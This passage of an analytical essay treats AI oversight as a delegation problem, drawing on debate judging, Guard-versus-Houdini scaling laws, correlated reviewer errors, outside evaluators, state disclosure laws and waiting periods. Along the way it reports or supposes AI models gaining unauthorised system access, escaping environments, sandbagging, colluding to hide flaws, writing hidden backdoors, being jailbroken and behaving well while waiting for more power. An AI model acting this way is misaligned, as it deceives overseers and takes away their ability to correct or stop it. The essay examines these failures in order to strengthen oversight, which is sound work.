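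People seem to make better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate could move judges towards the truth despite what they already believed. For groups of people, weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Debate gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings, and sometimes made them less accurate. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

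This could make oversight harder to automate. A company whose agents perform millions of tasks can't have people judge a debate about each one, so it would have to rely mostly on AI judges, which seem to benefit less from debate than people do. The results don't directly contradict the finding that debate helps weak judges, since a judge may find it easier to check a particular answer than to give up a mistaken belief.

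### How success falls as the gap widens

None of these experiments provides much evidence about a judge far less capable than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap. They set language models against each other in four games, in which a "Guard" tried to detect or prevent misconduct and a "Houdini" tried to get away with it.

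Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They gave each model a general rating, based on a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it played each role in each game. They then fitted lines showing how skill in a role rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points above it in general ability.

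| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the estimated advantage over guessing is less than two percentage points. In the other three games, a Guard acting at random would almost never win. Success generally falls further in all four games as the gap grows.

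These estimates already allow the overseer to close the gap in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step has a 76 per cent chance of success and both together have 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single step. With three steps, the chance falls to 56 per cent. In a game that favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. So dividing the gap helps only when the game favours the overseer.

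The games also differed in who gained from being more capable. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model looking for it, because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked. The working flaws they wrote were no better hidden than those of weaker models.

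The numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues used simple tasks and models of the GPT-4o generation, and they told the Houdinis to misbehave. They also assumed that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested, and that failures at different stages are unrelated. Their method is probably more useful than their percentages, because a developer could repeat it with current models and more realistic tasks.

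### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A debater can expose its opponent's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so 42 per cent of the time in one collection of 349 models and 60 per cent in another of 71. Both rates were at least about twice what would be expected by chance.

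Related models often made very similar errors. When two versions of Meta's Llama were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. But some apparently unrelated models also agreed more than expected, so using a reviewer from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Two excellent reviewers should make fewer mistakes than two mediocre ones, but they may have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

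*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. When several models got a legal question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer.

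A vote therefore seems a poor way to use several reviewers. The manager would do better to treat a lone dissent as an alarm and have somebody investigate, since at least one model dissented on nearly every question that the majority got wrong. But the dissenter would be mistaken in many of the cases investigated, and there would be no alarm when all the models were wrong together.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a title that gives an idea of how much a panel can lose when its judges' errors are correlated. If the errors of every pair of n judges have the same correlation, r, averaging their scores removes only as much random error as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two independent ones, a hundred are worth 2.2, and no number of them could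 be worth more than 2.3.

AI judges may also favor models similar to themselves. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own. Most of this research uses exam-style questions, and models' errors in spotting sabotage could overlap more or less than their errors on questions about Colombian law.

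### When silence suits both sides

Models could also see a problem and agree, in effect, not to mention it. Suppose winning a debate is worth 1 to each of two models and losing is worth 0. Both notice a security flaw, and whichever mentions it will win. If neither does, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. Mentioning the flaw therefore gains a model 0.5, so a model that cares only about winning will speak up. But if leaving the flaw in place is worth more than 0.5 to each, perhaps because it would help models like them avoid monitoring, both do better by keeping quiet.

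Two copies of one model might be able to coordinate without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason as it did. The foundries and the union in the earlier example would hide a dangerous process from Congress only if they shared an interest in keeping a plant open, but copies of a model could have a common interest from the start. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together against an automatic scorer in July 2026 were supposed to work separately. Engels and colleagues accept that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they leave this out of their estimates.

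Overseers could also monitor the agent's internal activity, which does not depend on a rival's willingness to speak. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved towards this kind of work. Overseers have mostly relied on a model's outputs and written reasoning. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More of what overseers need to know may therefore never appear in the text.

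The team has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. According to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. They could still help as a verifier, because their mistakes may differ from those of a model that reads only what the agent wrote. Researchers would have to measure whether the mistakes differ, as they have done for multiple-choice answers.

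### Work that nobody can easily mark

A reviewer that can find bugs may be much less useful when there is no agreed right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. This is a demanding test of a reviewer meant to raise the alarm, and a company that let AI agents choose its safety research would want to know if they were choosing badly.

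A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimated that another expert would agree with the researchers' choice 77 per cent of the time.

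The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If an agent chooses the worse of two proposals half the time, an objection from a reviewer as accurate as Fable 5 would raise the probability of a bad choice from 50 to 60 per cent. An objection from one of the experts would raise it to 77 per cent. A model that is strong on other tasks may still lack good judgement of this kind. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

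With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, too wide to rank the models. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little computation and no web search. Both might have done better with more time and resources. The benchmark also treats experts' opinions as the right answer, although a proposal they disliked could turn out to be the better one.

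Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments for eight AI research problems, each with a measurable score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that AI agents devised better remedies than 28 experienced researchers for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. They consider this work comparatively safe to hand over because remedies are tested against a benchmark rather than by flawed human judgement. An AI reviewer is likewise most useful for work that people could already check by other means.

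### What users notice

Users are the nearest equivalent to the employers and unions who complain about OSHA. They notice when an agent deletes a file, books the wrong flight or ignores an instruction. A single complaint is weak evidence, because complaining takes little effort and few users have reputations to lose. But users with separate experiences can confirm one another's reports, so a developer who receives hundreds of complaints about deleted files has good evidence of a fault.

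Users may also notice things that formal tests miss. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported mostly negative feedback from the model's users and described it as good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user wanted. These impressions were not counted, and people also complain about models that are merely tiresome. Both findings may be right, since 25 test scenarios cannot cover everything people ask a model to do.

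Users are much less likely to report an agent that does what they want but harms someone else. A man who persuades a model to help him make a poison has no reason to report it. Someone flattered by a chatbot into a bad decision may rate it highly. If the foundry's agent switches off the dust extraction at night to save electricity, the manager sees a lower bill, and the night-shift workers may not fall ill for ten years.

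Some harms have no victim who could recognise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could across many tasks. If an agent working on safety research overlooks one good idea in five, nobody receives a bad product that they can compare with a good one. The research goes more slowly, and people may blame the difficulty of the subject.

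Agents also harm strangers who don't know they have dealt with one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after somebody misconfigured an outside testing environment. The owner of such a system might notice an intrusion without knowing an AI had carried it out. Anthropic reported these incidents itself. A few days later, AISI reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests.

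### Employees and the duty to report

A developer's employees see models before release and know things that users cannot, such as how the company trained the models, which warnings its monitors produced and who decided to ignore those warnings. An employee who makes a public accusation risks losing his job and his shares in the company, and may be sued. Under the costly-action condition, these risks make the accusation more credible, but they also keep other people quiet.

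The company's own reports are easier to obtain and harder to trust. A developer knows the most about its models, but it also has the most to lose if legislators think they are dangerous. Anthropic blamed the summer incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this claim. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

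Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to provide some of this information, which *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It applies to companies that develop leading models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

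SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed such a danger might not be protected.

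Under the same law, an incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. But the developer can't report the deception until somebody detects it, so if the model deceives everyone at the company, the company won't file a report.

The penalties are modest. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. If a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone will discover an unreported incident, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and a short delay to a major release could easily cost more. Damage to its reputation would probably deter the developer more than the fine. A whistleblower raises the chance of discovery, so protecting employees also makes the fines more effective.

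Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Audits are a form of police-patrol oversight, so auditors can examine a company that nobody has complained about.

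### Outside evaluators

Some outside organisations already test models before release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a version without the separate filters that OpenAI normally runs alongside the model. This version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused more often under similar conditions. Versions with all the normal safeguards refused throughout, so the problem was in a second layer of protection. SecureBio told OpenAI four days after getting access. Before the public release on 17 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

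AISI had less success with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI could raise the alarm, but the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

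METR has had unusually close access to Anthropic. For a review it published on 20 October 2026, METR relied entirely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it did neither. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that from 15 October, six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their risk analyses.

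More access did not let outsiders see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been removed. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that no third party can check.

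*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that readers should not rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with similar personal ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

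METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's reputation depends on such candour, so it has something to lose by misleading people. But the risk to its reputation is a weak deterrent if nobody else can see enough of the evidence to catch a mistake, and it would not restore any access the company took away.

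The October review dealt with the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version. Their best guess was still that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is much better at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

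## Delegating step by step and taking authority back

A judgement about how far to trust an AI agent can go out of date within months, because developers keep releasing stronger models. Many writers therefore favour incremental delegation, in which the principal gives an agent more discretion in small steps and reviews each step before taking the next.

Governments seem to offer a precedent. No statute tells OSHA what to do about every substance, yet the agency seldom does anything outrageous, and Congress can step in if it does. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

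1. No mandate covers every case, but an agent can still act acceptably if it fills the gaps in small steps.
2. The principal can review each step.
3. The review tells her how much further she can safely go.
4. If she has gone too far, she can take the authority back.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They think that long before an organisation let an AI system make important decisions, the system "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it, so a system that took instructions so literally would never get to run a factory.

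Others have turned the idea into designs. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an AI system that learns one person's way of working and whose autonomy is "earned, not assumed". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) starts with people approving an agent's decisions and lets the agent do more as it proves reliable, while people can still monitor it and undo its work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) focuses on the fourth premise, proposing that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence for trusting it weakens and grow again when the evidence recovers, but never beyond a ceiling the principal has set.

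### How legislatures widen and withdraw authority

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) explicitly compares delegating to AI agents with delegation in government. Institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action, and people could do the same with AI agents. An agent would act alone within the approved limits, ask at the boundary, and refer the matter to someone else or do nothing outside them.

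OSHA has mostly filled in the details of its mandate one substance at a time. In 1989 it set new limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw the rule out three years later because the agency had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. OSHA went back to limits it had adopted in 1971, many of which still apply. Regulating one substance at a time may have spared employers some careless rules, but it has left workers with limits based on 1960s science.

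Agencies may also behave acceptably for reasons that have little to do with how gradually they were given power. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, organisations can tolerate giving insiders wide powers because of the institutional controls around them, and AI agents change those controls as well as replacing the workers.

Congress reviews agencies most regularly through their budgets, which run out every year. Since the 1970s, it has barred OSHA from spending its budget on inspecting most farms with ten or fewer employees. The 1970 Act covers those farms, so Congress took back part of OSHA's authority without amending the Act.

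A regular review is of little use if the reviewers can't see what the agent is doing. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records for terrorism investigations, but a sunset clause meant the power would expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. Congress did so in 2006, 2010 and 2011. Many of the legislators who voted for the later renewals did not know that the National Security Agency had been using the power since 2006 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress banned bulk collection two years later.

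The third premise has weaker support in the history of government. Legislatures seldom widen an agency's powers as a reward for good work. Congress gave OSHA nearly all its authority at once, and it expanded NHTSA's duties after the agency missed the Firestone defects. Licensing is a closer match. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo.

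A new law is the obvious tool for the fourth premise. In November 2000, OSHA issued a rule on repetitive strain injuries after about ten years of work. Congress overturned it the following March under a 1996 law that provides a fast procedure for rejecting new rules. President Clinton would have vetoed the resolution, but he had left office in January, and President Bush signed it. Congress did not overturn another rule this way until 2017, because the procedure usually works only when a new president dislikes what the previous president's agencies did.

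Emergency powers have been harder to reclaim. When Congress regulated them in 1976, it reserved the right to end a president's emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled out such arrangements in 1983, and Congress then changed the law so that it could end an emergency only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

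A sunset clause avoids this problem by making withdrawal the default. In the earlier dust example, an agency that wanted 9 could set the rule at 8 because the president would veto any change. Now suppose the agency's authority expires every five years, and without renewal there is no rule, which counts as 0. The House, which wanted 3, prefers 0 to anything above 6, so it would refuse to renew the authority of an agency that had chosen 8. To keep its authority, the agency would have to set the rule no higher than 6.

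This works only if the House could tolerate letting the authority lapse. Most Texas agencies expire on a set date, usually every twelve years, unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing five of them, including the board that licenses doctors. The state could not do without the board, so the governor called a special session to save it. The lieutenant governor had already been using the unfinished renewal as leverage for unrelated bills.

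### What a hundred clean decisions prove

Suppose the foundry's AI agent has made 100 decisions about lights and timers, and the manager has found nothing wrong with any of them. She can estimate the chance that the next decision fails using the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If she began with no idea of the failure rate, and so treated every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, that chance is 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. After 100 successes, it is 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

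On the same assumptions, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of failing on its next decision has about a 50 per cent chance of failing at least once in its next 100. She also needs a longer record when failures cost more. If she accepts an expected loss of $100 per decision, about 100 clean decisions are enough when a failure costs $10,000, but she needs about 10,000 clean decisions when it costs $1 million. Under a similar rule in *Toward a Science of Intent*, a more serious action must be more likely to fall within the approved limits before the agent may take it alone.

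The calculation assumes that she would have noticed any failure. If she would notice only some failures, she can conclude less from 100 apparently clean decisions.

| Share of failures the manager would notice | Estimated chance that the next decision fails |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in 10 | 10% |
| One in 100 | 42% |
| None | 50% |

In the last row, her estimate is the same as it was before the agent did anything. The agent's record looks the same to her in every row.

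The next task must also resemble the earlier ones. If the manager gives the agent control of the dust extraction, its record with the lights may not apply. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the new work differs in a way that matters, and that she would know nothing about the failure rate if it did. Her estimate of the chance that the next decision fails then rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Small steps help because each new task is a lot like the last, but after many of them the work can still be very different from the tasks on which the agent earned its record.

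The two conditions tend to fail together as the work becomes harder. The early record comes from tasks that people could do themselves, which is why they could check the results. People most want to delegate tasks they cannot do, and a reviewer may not recognise failures in that work. AI reviewers might help, but weaker models are unreliable judges of stronger ones. An OSHA inspector's twenty-year record still applies to her because she is the same person, but a developer may replace an AI model every few months, and the new version has no record of its own.

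An agent that was deliberately waiting for more power would also have a clean record. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her agent is waiting and will behave perfectly until it controls the whole plant. Otherwise, it is an ordinary agent that fails on average once in 100 decisions, and she would notice any failure. An ordinary agent has only a 37 per cent chance of making 100 decisions without a failure. If her agent does so, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is waiting from 10 to 23 per cent.

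Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility and regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. They point out that better AI also improves the detection of deception, and that developers can examine a system's internals. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are right, people could still review its work. Their doubt was easier to share in 2025 than it is now. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is now surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

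Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of self-driving cars with social media also limits the argument. When a self-driving car injures somebody, the public usually knows which company to blame. Researchers still disagree about whether social media feeds harm their users, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces and regulators have worked badly there. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others like social media. Incremental delegation suits the first kind much better, because the failures show up before the next step.

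### Taking authority back from an agent that people need

Suppose an AI agent's bad habits cost the foundry $5,000 a week. If running the plant without the agent would cost an extra $2,000 a week, the manager gains by withdrawing its authority. Two years later, the engineers who used to do the work have left, and running the plant without the agent would cost an extra $20,000 a week. The manager still has the right to withdraw the agent's authority, but she would now lose money by doing so unless its drift cost the foundry more than $20,000 a week.

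In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) use the term "failure by success" for what happens when AI saves a government time and money, so the government uses more of it and loses the staff who knew how to do the work. In their experiment on how the public might react, 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of how officials or AI systems handled taxes, welfare claims and bail.

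When the descriptions mentioned only the benefits of AI, trust in government rose moderately, but people also felt less in control. When the descriptions also warned about dependence on AI and the loss of human expertise, 81.6 per cent of readers felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 per cent of those who read about human officials. These readers were reacting to a warning about a hypothetical case, so the figures don't show that any government has lost the ability to withdraw an AI system's authority. The figures suggest that voters would object to dependence on AI if they knew about it, though the human experts might be gone by then.

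Speed is another obstacle, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reviews its work. In August 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had the authority to switch the software off, but needed most of an hour to understand what was happening.

An AI agent cannot always ask a person before it acts. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a self-driving car has only a fraction of a second to avoid an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if a person must approve every action, the person tends to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins the business. They prefer audits, live monitoring and automatic circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. A circuit breaker can act as fast as the agent, but it only guards against dangers that someone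 has thought to measure.

Taking authority back, even promptly, doesn't undo what the agent has already done. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore recommends stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. A legislature could sensibly do the same, but someone has to know which actions are reversible. Switching off the dust extraction can look reversible because the manager can switch it back on in a second, but she can't remove the silica that her workers have already inhaled.

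The same applies to an agent that has escaped its environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At that point the principal cannot take its authority back, whatever the contract says.

### Control that moves without anyone seizing it

The manager may also keep all her formal authority and still lose control. Suppose the agent drafts each day's changes to the plant and she signs them. With each draft, it shows her a summary and five of the plant's 40 sensor readings. She checks the other 35 for the first week, but after 100 good drafts that seems a waste of time. The agent now controls what she knows when she signs, though nobody has given it new authority. A good track record therefore leads to weaker reviews, even though those reviews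 are supposed to add to the record.

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds the same pattern in imperial China. Emperors made the final decisions but could not read every report, so whoever sorted and drafted the documents gained lasting power. Tang dynasty emperors used court eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor first. The emperor still made the decisions, but the eunuchs determined which problems seemed urgent, often without needing to falsify anything. Niu thinks AI systems that search records, rank them and draft recommendations could occupy the same position.

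Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024. Those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these governments handle failures internally, so the public is less likely to hear of them. They may instead have fewer failures, and Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

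Niu proposes putting some friction back into the process, in a form that auditors can check. On a few randomly chosen days, the foundry manager could look at all 40 readings and write down her own decision before opening the agent's draft. This would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors extended this kind of worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI systems take over more of the work, that need weakens, and strikes and boycotts lose leverage. Each replacement might be reasonable, since an organisation that kept slower human workers would lose to one that did not. Changes in the economy would then affect politics, as those who profit from AI influence the laws. People could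 permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever revolted.

People whose own AI systems were loyal could use them to notice what was happening and organise against it. This argument has some merit, but it requires people to act before they lose their leverage. Pensioners are a more encouraging precedent, because they keep a great deal of political influence even though employers and armies don't need them. However, the states they live in still depend on the rest of the population.

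In response to a similar argument about accumulating harms, Narayanan and Kapoor say they consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also expect people to remain in control of important decisions, mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That would not prevent the losses Kulveit and co-authors describe, since an AI system can serve its company very well while making workers unnecessary. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Gradual change gives people time to respond, but it can also mean no single step seems worth resisting.

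### A waiting period and a duty to accept shutdown

A developer's most consequential step is letting a new model help build the next one. If each model speeds up work on its successor, people may have less time to review every step. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

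Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The wait would give people time to object, like the delay before a proposed rule takes effect. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that this delay freed staff for security work and helped the company fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

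The wait might slow progress less than it appears to. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

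As a review of each step, the proposal should be judged by what people can find out in sixty days. AISI's experts got around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and SecureBio found a serious fault in GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. Sixty days is plenty of time to find problems like those, but it is probably too short to discover that a model does slightly worse safety research than it could, or that it is waiting for more power.

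A waiting period also differs from a sunset clause because the developer can use the model after 60 days unless somebody stops it, whereas a power with a sunset clause ends unless somebody renews it. Amodei's plan would let government or licensed testers block both a model's release and its training, but they would need enough evidence to justify a decision that could cost the developer billions. The earlier disputes over access suggest that they might not have it.

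Microsoft has concentrated on the fourth premise. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) describes a 37-page draft code of conduct that the company plans to use in developing models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* also favours systems that mostly work in one field and have limited autonomy, which would restrict their reach.

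Congress has never been able to train an agency to welcome its own abolition, so a developer who could reliably train a model to welcome being stopped would have an advantage over any legislature. But when Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, and a model's willingness to stop does not make stopping it any less disruptive. The Texas medical board would have closed on schedule in 2017 without resisting, but the governor called the legislature back because the state still needed someone to license its doctors.
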